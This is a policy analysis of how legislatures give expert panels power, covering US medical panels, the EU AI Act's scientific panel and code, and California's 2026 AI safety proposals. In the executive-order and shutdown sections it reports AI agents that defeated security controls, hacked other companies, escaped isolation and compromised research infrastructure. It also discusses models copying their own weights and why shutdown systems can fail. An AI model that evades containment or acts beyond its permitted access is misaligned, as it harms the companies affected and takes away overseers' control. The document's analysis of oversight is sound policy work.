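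A second attempt at the same idea failed. In 2010 Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a panel of 15 experts who would propose limits on spending by Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Their proposals would take effect unless Congress passed a substitute. Opponents portrayed the board as an unelected body that would ration care. Spending never grew fast enough to trigger its powers, no president nominated any members, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

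Legislators accepted the base-closure commission because they already agreed on the aim and needed protection from their own voters. They had no such agreement on cutting Medicare. AI safety probably falls in between. Many legislators say they want outside checks on frontier models, but they disagree about whether developers should need approval before a release. The bases also belonged to the government, while a list of AI safety duties would fall on private companies, which could challenge each duty in court.

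### Medical advice that insurers must follow

The US Preventive Services Task Force comes closest to giving experts direct legal power. Its 16 volunteers review the evidence on preventive care, such as cancer screening, and grade each service. An "A" means they are highly certain of a substantial net benefit, and a "B" means they are at least moderately certain of a moderate one. From 1984 until 2010, doctors and insurers could ignore these grades. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most health insurers to cover any service with an A or B at no cost to the patient. More than 40 services have qualified, including diabetes screening, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease, and physical therapy to prevent falls.

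Congress wrote the duty once, and the experts' grades continue to determine what it covers, so Congress did not have to vote on each of these services. An AI statute could similarly require developers to pass whatever safety tests an expert body currently recommends.

Several small businesses and individuals who objected to the coverage rules went to court. They argued that people with this much power were "principal officers" of the United States, whom the president must nominate and the Senate must confirm. The health secretary had appointed the Task Force himself. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (US Supreme Court, 2025), six of the nine justices ruled that the members were "inferior officers", whom the head of a department may appoint if Congress allows it. The coverage requirement survived, but the reasoning that saved it also made clear how much control the secretary has:

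- **Appointment.** The secretary chooses the members.
- **Removal.** He can dismiss them at any time for any reason. Congress had called the Task Force "independent", but the justices held that this word alone does not protect anyone's job. They read it mainly as a ban on undue influence from members' outside employers and professional associations.
- **Review.** At least a year passes before insurers must act on a new A or B, and during that time the secretary can block it. He could also issue a regulation under which no grade takes effect until he approves it.

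The secretary cannot order the Task Force to award an A. But the majority pointed out that he could ask members to withdraw a grade he disliked, replace those who refused, and ask the new members to withdraw it.

Before 2010 the members only gave advice, so they were not officers. They became officers when Congress attached a legal duty to their grades. Members of an AI panel whose conclusions bound developers would presumably become officers too, and Congress would then have to choose between Senate confirmation, which is slow, and supervision by a politician.

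The Task Force's next meeting was scheduled for July 2025, shortly after the ruling. The health department canceled it without explanation, the first such cancellation in the panel's 40 years, according to AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers. After the July 2026 meeting was also postponed, Avalere Health's *What Does Another USPSTF Meeting Cancellation Mean for Preventive Care Recommendations?* reported that the Task Force had not met since March 2025. Members kept reviewing evidence every week, but they need a formal meeting to vote. *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force at a Crossroads*, by former chairs Krist and Barry, reports five new recommendations in 2025, compared with the usual 20 or more.

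The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed the chair and vice-chair in May 2026 and named eight new members in September, including a diagnostic radiologist and a specialist in health finance, as Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) reported. Krist and Barry had warned against moving away from primary care doctors, who they think are better trained to weigh small benefits against harm to healthy people. Specialists may overestimate how common or serious the diseases they treat are. Krist and Barry are defending the kind of panel they once led, but their concern would also apply to AI, where an expert in one danger might rate it above all others.

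HealthDay's *RFK Jr Fires Two Leaders of Major US Health Task Force* reports more direct interference. Two former leaders of the Task Force said the administration had stopped it from publishing a recommendation in favour of self-testing for cervical cancer. If they are right, officials did not need the formal power to block a grade. While a new recommendation is held up, the old grades stay in force, so patients keep their existing coverage. That is tolerable for cancer screening, where good advice can last for years, but a list of AI safety tests that nobody could update for 18 months would be badly out of date.

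### The vaccine committee

A second group of medical experts has lost far more of its independence. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, most insurers have to cover the vaccine. In June 2025 Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members and appointed replacements. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. Congress had not changed the law that linked insurance coverage to the committee's advice.

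The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people and had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to be balanced. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the committee's votes. He also blocked a separate CDC decision to cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

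The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the appeals court's chief judge said at the 6 October hearing that the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. By early December there was no sign of a ruling, and the committee, which had not met since March, lacked enough members to issue recommendations, including on flu vaccines. A court could stop the government from using an unbalanced committee but could not replace it with a better one.

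Even this protection does not cover the Preventive Services Task Force, because Congress exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Opponents of Kennedy's eight new appointees would need another legal ground to challenge them.

Some states have stopped relying on the vaccine committee. In September 2025 California amended several laws that had referred to the committee's advice. The laws now use its recommendations as of 1 January 2025 as a baseline, which the state's health department can modify. A legislature that ties a legal duty to an expert body's advice can therefore remove the link later, but until it does, the duty can change whenever the body's membership does.

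### What an EU alert can do

The European Union gave independent experts a formal role in enforcing its AI Act. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 people to a scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. At least 80% must come from the EU and a few associated countries, with no more than three from any one country. Members may not work for a developer of general-purpose AI or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This is much stricter than the rules for the 2018 expert group, half of whose members came from industry.

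The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Commission's AI Office. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons behind it.

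The Commission then decides whether to use its enforcement powers and whether to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which would subject its developer to the strictest duties. The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, provides only that the Commission "may" do these things. The article sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the Commission to give reasons for doing nothing. In this respect, the panel has less influence over the Commission than the American research commission had over a health secretary in 1974.

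The panel can also ask for information about a model if a third of its members agree. The request has to go through the Commission, which can refuse it, and developers have no direct obligation to the panel.

In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for the year before it gained full enforcement powers in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

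By late November 2026 no alert had become public. Uuk reports that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, attended meetings that month on how the EU's advisory bodies could work together, and does not mention an alert. The panel may have sent one in confidence, or it may have seen little need because the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, unprompted, about their safety incidents. An alert would matter more if the Commission were reluctant to act, for example during a trade dispute with the United States. To avoid acting, the Commission would have to ignore a documented warning from its own experts, and it would look negligent if the model later did serious harm.

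### A code that experts drafted

Experts had more influence over the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Act does not explain how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. In September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups and asked them to write the details. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part in the consultations. The experts published three drafts, then a final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and only 23 days before the duties took effect.

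Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. A developer that signs can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, while one that uses its own method can expect more questions. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Breaching the code is not itself an offence, though it may well be evidence that the developer has broken the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

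The text became shorter and narrower between the first draft and the last.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that developers must always consider | Six in the first draft, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research | Four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Length of the safety part | 16 commitments in the third draft | Ten commitments |
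| Measuring compliance | Numerous performance indicators in the second draft | Most indicators gone |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required in the third draft, with exceptions | Still required, with exceptions |

Developers must still look for risks beyond the four, so the shorter list did not entirely remove discrimination or automated AI research from the code. But a developer now has more room to conclude that these risks do not apply to its model. Campaigners blamed industry pressure and complained that the developers of the largest models had separate workshops with the experts. Companies answered that earlier drafts went beyond the Act's requirements, which was a fair objection because the code was meant only to explain the Act.

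The EU code kept outside evaluation, which is the most interesting difference from California. Under the code, independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The code also gives developers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the type of harm. California's legislators removed audits from a bill that was still pending, whereas EU legislators had already passed the duty to evaluate models, so companies could argue only about the details. Companies also knew that the Commission could write binding rules itself if the experts failed to produce an adequate code in time.

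The Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, had the final say on whether the experts' code was adequate, and confirmed on 1 August 2025 that it was. But they were judging a finished text close to a legal deadline, which gave them good reason to accept it.

### How much power a legislature can give away

American courts let Congress delegate power if it gives the recipient an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935. A law that told an agency to prevent AI models from causing mass casualties, and listed what it could require of developers, would probably pass this test. Other rules are stricter. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges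 no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A law that left experts to work out their own powers would therefore be risky.

Congress also cannot let private experts regulate others on their own authority. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates how much telecommunications firms must pay into a fund. The scheme was lawful because the federal agency kept the final decision. An AI testing laboratory could presumably recommend test standards if an agency likewise made the final decision.

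These federal limits do not stop a state from giving experts power under its own constitution. California's courts let the legislature leave much of the detail to others, provided it settles the fundamental policy and includes safeguards against abuse. SB 1047's proposed Board of Frontier Models relied on this kind of delegation, as does California's plan to certify independent verification organisations.

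The EU's limits go back to *Meroni*, a 1958 case about a levy on steel companies. The Court of Justice ruled that EU institutions may give outside bodies clearly defined executive powers that others can review, but not wide discretion over policy. It relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014, when it allowed a financial agency to ban certain trades in an emergency because the law spelled out the conditions. The Court would very likely not let a scientific panel decide for itself which AI risks were acceptable and fine developers accordingly, but it might let a panel order a specific test under specific conditions.

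EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for the Parliament and the Council, but let them delegate the rest to the Commission. The AI Act uses this to let the Commission update the law's computation threshold of 10^25 operations. A change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This resembles the base-closure procedure, except that the Commission makes the proposal and experts only advise it. California's legislature, by contrast, has to pass a new statute to change its threshold.

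These doctrines reflect a disagreement about who should answer for mistakes. The majority in *Braidwood* thought it essential that an elected official, or someone who answers to an elected president, can overrule an official whose decisions bind the public. If experts required a test that drove small developers out of business for no benefit, voters would need someone to blame. But the same control let one politician replace an entire vaccine committee. With such control over AI panels, a government close to the industry might dismiss strict experts, and one hostile to it might appoint alarmists.

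Legislators can make abuse harder without removing control. They can stagger terms, divide appointments among several institutions, and list the qualifications that members need. They can allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, although the Trump administration has challenged such protections in the Supreme Court. Perhaps the most useful safeguard is to make overrides public. If a minister had to publish the experts' advice alongside his reasons in order to block a safety test, he would keep the final decision but would have to defend it.

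### What an AI law would have to contain

If a panel recommends that developers give outside testers 30 days with each new frontier model before release, the recommendation's effect depends on the powers the legislature has already granted.

| Design | If politicians do nothing | What the legislature must provide first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel | The recommendation lapses | Nothing |
| Duty to respond | An official misses a deadline, and developers can still refuse the testers | A deadline, a duty to give reasons, and an official with power to require testing |
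| EU-style alert | The regulator is free to ignore the warning | Powers to investigate and order changes |
| Expert-drafted code | Developers still have to meet the underlying duty, with less guidance on how | A duty to test, and a regulator that can judge other methods |
| Acceptance by default | Testing becomes compulsory after a fixed period | Power for an agency to impose such duties, and a procedure for rejecting them |
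| Automatic legal effect | Testing becomes compulsory once any waiting period ends | The duty itself, penalties, and rules on appointing and removing the experts |

New expert advice becomes a binding rule without another political decision only if it is accepted by default or has automatic legal effect. A code comes close if the duty behind it is already law. A duty to respond would achieve little in California at present, because even if the governor promptly agreed with all of the experts' advice, the governor would still have to wait for the legislature.

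Automatic effect is best suited to questions that experts can answer from evidence, such as which test best detects a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. The legislature would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk, as Hadfield and Clark propose, and decide whether anyone may stop a release. Such a law would also need a shorter waiting period than the year insurers get. Sixty days might be enough for a minister to decide whether to block a test and for developers to prepare for it.

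Legislators would also have to plan for a panel that stops working, as both American medical panels did. The statute could let the remaining members vote when seats are empty, or hand the task to a named technical agency if the panel misses a deadline. Otherwise, a government that disliked the tests could leave developers with an obsolete list by not appointing anyone.

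## California's second panel and its proposals of November 2026

When California's second AI panel reported to Governor Newsom, he had less than seven weeks left in office, compared with eighteen months when the first panel reported, and the legislature was in recess. He could publish the second panel's recommendations, but his successor and the next legislature will decide what to do with them.

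### The September order

California Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public. In the order, he cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. He also cited AI agents that, alone or in groups, had defeated companies' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. He added that some industry leaders had asked for stricter regulation.

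The order gave the Government Operations Agency three deadlines:

| Deadline | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting national experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the criteria and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| 1 December 2027 | Complete the preparations that a second new law requires for AI auditors, and start to carry it out |

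For the November report, the agency had to assess at least four ideas. The first was to place independent verifiers inside the laboratories. The second was to have outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 already requires. The third was a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside organisation would keep testing. The fourth was to broaden the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the kind of loss of control that large developers had recently reported.

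Newsom asked whether these ideas were technically feasible and likely to be effective, but not what they would cost or whether they would drive developers out of the state, so the report is unlikely to settle those objections.

The order binds the agency only as long as the governor wants it to. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election, takes office on 4 January 2027 and can revoke it. Both 2027 deadlines fall in his term. Revoking the order would remove Newsom's deadlines, but the agency would still have to do its work on verifiers and auditors because statutes require it.

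### The advisers and the agency

Newsom named four advisers on 23 September, which left them 54 days until the deadline. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduces them:

- **Jason Goldman** led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years, and later became the White House's first Chief Digital Officer.
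- **Gillian Hadfield** of Johns Hopkins University studies legal and technical systems for governing AI.
- **Alondra Nelson** of the Institute for Advanced Study ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for part of the Biden administration.
- **Rob Reich** of Stanford University is a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

None of the four held a post at a frontier developer, according to these biographies, so the panel was harder to accuse of industry influence than its predecessor. But critics could object that all four already favoured oversight. In her statement on joining, Nelson praised the order for addressing "not whether to govern AI, but how". Hadfield had spent years arguing for licensed private regulators, and the report recommended something similar. Three of the four had also served in Democratic administrations, which could make it harder for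 California to persuade a Republican president.

The Governor of California states that the Government Operations Agency developed *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the four experts and the emergency office. Politicians and journalists have called the report the panel's work, but the experts did not write it themselves. This matters because the agency answers to the governor and would administer some of the new rules. An outsider cannot tell which proposals came from the experts and which from officials, or whether any of the four experts disagreed.

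### Two new laws on auditors

Newsom had signed two laws on independent assessment earlier in September, neither of which requires developers to undergo audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists them among the few AI bills he had signed by the middle of that month.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Senator Jerry McNerney | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan |
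| Subject | Independent verification organisations, which review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them | AI auditors, who assess whether AI systems comply with state law |
| What the state must do | Write the criteria and certify organisations that meet them | Create a registry of auditors |
| What assessors must do | Meet the criteria if they want certification | Meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity |
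| What frontier developers must do | Nothing; they may hire a certified organisation | Nothing, unless another law requires an audit |

The executive order shows that admitting verifiers is voluntary under SB 813, because it asks the agency to consider amending the law to require large developers to do so. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill defined an "advanced safety standard". This suggests that the drafters expected some developers to seek a certificate for doing more than the minimum, perhaps to reassure customers or insurers.

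The two laws still help, because compulsory audits require competent auditors. California lawmakers had postponed the audits in an early version of SB 53 to 2030 because they lacked people qualified to do them. By the end of 2027 the state should have a list of assessors and rules for their conduct, and it will then lack only a requirement to use them.

### What the agency recommended

The agency endorsed the main ideas in Newsom's order and added several of its own, including state safety standards and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists many of the details. Almost all the proposals need a new statute.

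| Proposal | What existing law allows | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safety standards set by the state | SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own standards | A statute, which could leave the details to an agency |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Developers may arrange it voluntarily | A statute to make it compulsory |
| Licences for verifiers, which the state can revoke | SB 813 provides for certification | Mostly agency criteria; a statute if the state is to assign verifiers to developers |
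| Reports of critical incidents within 48 hours, and of more kinds of incident | SB 53 sets a 15-day limit and a narrow definition | A statute |
| State power to order an emergency shutdown | The attorney general can ask a court for an order; the governor has general emergency powers | A statute for a dependable power |
| Limits on RSI, and disclosure of the computing power used to automate AI development | Nothing specific | A statute |
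| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | SB 53 covers certain current employees | A statute |
| A surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute | Lawmakers can fund CalCompute from the budget | A statute, possibly with a two-thirds vote |

Ziosi describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions. The agency's first proposal would change that by having the state set a minimum standard, which developers could not lower when a rival lowered its own. The state would refer to national and international standards, which should save it some work, but those standards contain few measurable limits for frontier models.

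Testing would also go much further than the yearly compliance audit in Illinois. A verifier could examine a model when it is partly trained, again before release, and while customers are using it. This would cover internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would also give verifiers access to a company's most valuable secrets, so the criteria for certifying them will have to cover security as well as skill.

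Verifiers depend on the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The agency suggested that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers, so that a strict verifier would not lose its next contract, but it left the decision to lawmakers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in a comment reproduced in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), noted that the report does not settle who pays verifiers and who selects them. He found it encouraging that the report left this to the legislature. But the scheme's independence depends on these choices, and companies will lobby hardest on them.

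The proposal on incidents responds to an obvious failure of SB 53, which none of the summer's breakouts had triggered. A 48-hour limit would be shorter than New York's 72 hours. Bullock liked the proposal but warned that much depends on the exact legal text, as the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 had shown.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing, points out that the same document would also count a company that invests heavily in AI research as a large developer, whatever its revenue. Under SB 53, a company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, even if it had the most dangerous model in the state.

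The agency's plan for RSI is less clear. The governor's office describes a power to cap it, but Bullock, who had read the report, wrote in capital letters that it was banning RSI. A ban would apply as soon as the statute took effect, while a power to cap would have no effect until an official used it. Lawmakers will also have to decide how much human involvement keeps a project from counting as RSI. A model that designs its successor entirely alone is an extreme case, but a project whose engineers approve an AI's suggestions without reading them carefully is not far from it.

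### Back to the bill Newsom vetoed

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required a shutdown capability, outside audits and quick incident reports. The agency recommended all of these, in most cases in a stronger form. The new verifiers would test models throughout, rather than check compliance once a year as SB 1047's auditors would have. The new proposal would also let the state order developers to use the shutdown capability. SB 1047 did not limit the use of AI to develop AI.

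Newsom objected in 2024 that SB 1047 imposed strict standards even on basic uses of a large model. The agency now proposes baseline standards for all AI developers, which could be even broader, depending on how lawmakers define them. He also objected that the bill did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and applying standards to all developers does address that objection.

The change is consistent with Newsom's stated view that law should follow evidence, because far more evidence existed by September 2026. A supporter of SB 1047 would reply that its safeguards were meant to be in place before the incidents that supplied that evidence. Politics may also have played a part, since Newsom released the report in Washington and many people expect him to run for president. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*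 (2026) reports that he urged Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least treat it as a floor.

### Support, and a new governor

The governor's office collected comments only from people who liked the report. Several have a professional interest in it. AVERI wants auditing to become universal, and Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, sponsored SB 813. Freedman called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of independent verification organisations and congratulated Hadfield on it, though he expected disputes over cost, timing and federal power. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed the embedded evaluators and the state's power to require corrective action. These endorsements show that advocates consider the proposals serious, but they are little help in predicting how many legislators will vote for them.

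Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the second panel's discussion of independent evaluation. Cuéllar had previously co-led California's first panel.

Becerra's position matters more, and it changed quickly. On the day of the executive order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither candidate for governor would commit to firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements that Newsom had called for. Two months later, as governor-elect, Becerra promised to "move quickly with the Legislature". He said he wanted robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" in law, and that developers "do not get to grade their own safety".

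He called the recommendations a starting point and did not mention limits on RSI. He promised only to begin work on legislation in January. California's constitution normally prevents a committee from hearing a bill until 30 days after it is introduced. A statute passed in the ordinary way during 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028.

Two routes are faster. Lawmakers can make an urgent statute take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The governor can also call a special session, whose laws take effect on the 91st day after it ends. AVERI asked Newsom to call one or to use his existing powers, arguing that "Frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar". A special session would have let him sign the law himself, but legislators would have had to draft and debate very difficult provisions within weeks.

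### Whether a shutdown order would work

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually stop it by cutting off its computing power. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. This was the easiest case, because the company cooperated and the models were under its control.

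The emergency California has in mind is harder to handle. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI admits that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. A shutdown system that depends on the same infrastructure could fail when it is most needed. It would be safer to cut power or network connections through separate equipment, and to have outsiders test this regularly, as Newsom's order suggested. Detection is a separate problem, because officials cannot order the shutdown of an agent that nobody has noticed.

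The most serious limit of the shutdown power is that a Californian order could stop a developer's service but leave copies of the model running. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has taken them, thousands of people may be running the model on their own machines. A model that copied its own weights to a rented server would pose the same problem. For such models, the useful precautions come before release, which is a reason to adopt the testing proposal along with the shutdown power.

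Shutting down a widely used model also causes harm, because hospitals, software companies and cyber defenders may rely on it, and some would have no replacement ready. The state could reduce this harm by ordering narrower steps first, such as suspending one type of agent, blocking internet access or returning customers to an older model. Rasser's title also calls for an option between inaction and a complete shutdown. According to Lost Coast Outpost, California's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the developer would normally have a chance to act first.

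Without a new statute, the governor might try to use the California Emergency Services Act. It lets him declare a state of emergency for disasters, including cyberterrorism, and gives him broad powers over private property while the emergency lasts. No governor has used it to switch off an AI model. A developer could argue in court that a rogue AI agent's actions are not terrorism, and the dispute might not be settled before the emergency ends.

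### What developers might resist

The leading developers no longer oppose regulation as such. In its policy paper, OpenAI calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements, and it supports independent assessments and government measures to help pace frontier AI development. But it wants "harmonized" frameworks. A company with that position can support a Californian law in principle while opposing the parts that differ from rules elsewhere.

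Limits on RSI would directly affect OpenAI's plans. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published three days after Newsom's order, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI hopes to work with that system on alignment and to keep people involved in self-improvement. Automated research may produce better safety methods as well as more capable models, which is a serious argument against a crude cap, although OpenAI would profit from both. A law could exempt computing power spent on safety, but developers would then have a reason to label as much of their work as possible "safety".

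Smaller developers have a different complaint. Universal standards and outside testing take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's. The trade associations that criticised SB 53 for sparing small companies may find the alternative less attractive once they see what it costs.

### Federal preemption and the courts

Congress can pass a law that overrides California's rules. When the first panel reported in June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package, according to Government Technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution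 or a federal statute.

None of the three main federal bills of December 2026 would override stricter state laws. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft Anthropic has offered Congress would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model. If Congress passed something similar, California could lose its shutdown power before ever using it. There is a respectable case for a single authority, because fifty states with their own shutdown powers could give a developer contradictory orders. But nobody could then stop a model if the federal authority was unwilling to.

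State law also gives way when it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress has not mentioned preemption. A voluntary federal framework creates little conflict, because a company can follow both it and California law. But if a federal agency legally required a developer to keep a model available, for example for national defence, and California ordered it turned off, California would very probably lose. California also cannot regulate the federal government's own use of a model on federal computers.

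Developers could also bring constitutional challenges, and might argue that California is regulating computers in Texas. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Under that ruling, a rule for models sold in California would be easier to defend than a limit on research in another state that never leads to a sale in California. Many of the developers have their headquarters in California, though, which strengthens the state's claim to regulate them.

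Disclosure duties can be challenged on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to report computing power or security breaches is easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk, because the information is more factual.

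A company facing an emergency shutdown might also complain that it had no hearing. Courts have long let officials act first in a real emergency if the owner can contest the decision promptly afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food without a prior hearing when inspectors considered it rotten, because the owner could sue later. A California statute would therefore be legally safer if it defined the emergency, set a short time limit on each order and guaranteed a quick appeal.

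### The first bills

Legislators began before Becerra took office. On 7 December, the first day of the new session, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor, which in California means a supporter who helps to develop and promote a bill, along with the Secure AI Project and another campaign group, Encode. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents it as a way to keep safety in step with AI's abilities. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) explains how it would work:

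1. The leading developers would report every month on their most advanced models, including how much computing power went to safety and how much to making models more capable.
2. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
3. The law would cap the share of computing power that a developer could devote to RSI.
4. A developer would have to wait for a set period before using a new model internally to train others.
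5. The emergency office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and could adjust both.

Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. Nobody has yet worked out what the independent evaluation would cost.

The quarterly reviews address a weakness of SB 53, whose thresholds only the legislature can change. They would also give a disaster-response office power over the pace of research at some of the world's most valuable companies. The office would need far more technical staff to use that power sensibly.

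A cap on the share of computing power used for RSI would let companies with more chips do more of it. If the cap were 10%, a developer with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for RSI, while a rival with 200,000 chips could use only 20,000. The largest company would keep its lead, and any company could raise its limit by buying more chips. An absolute cap would avoid these problems, but it would become outdated as chips and training methods improved, unless the office kept adjusting it. Evaluators would also have to classify work that serves two purposes, such as training a model to write better code, which customers want and which also speeds up AI research.

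Becker was not alone. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that two Bay Area senators introduced legislation to slow RSI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards, strengthen human oversight and require developers to have emergency shutdown plans. This requirement is weaker than the state power that the agency recommended and Becerra promised, because the company would still decide when to use its plan.

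Lawmakers thus started with limits on RSI, which both Newsom's order and Becerra's pledge had left out. The bills had authors within three weeks of the report, faster than in 2025 only because a new session was opening. Lawmakers have until 2028 to pass the bills, and companies have just as long to seek amendments.
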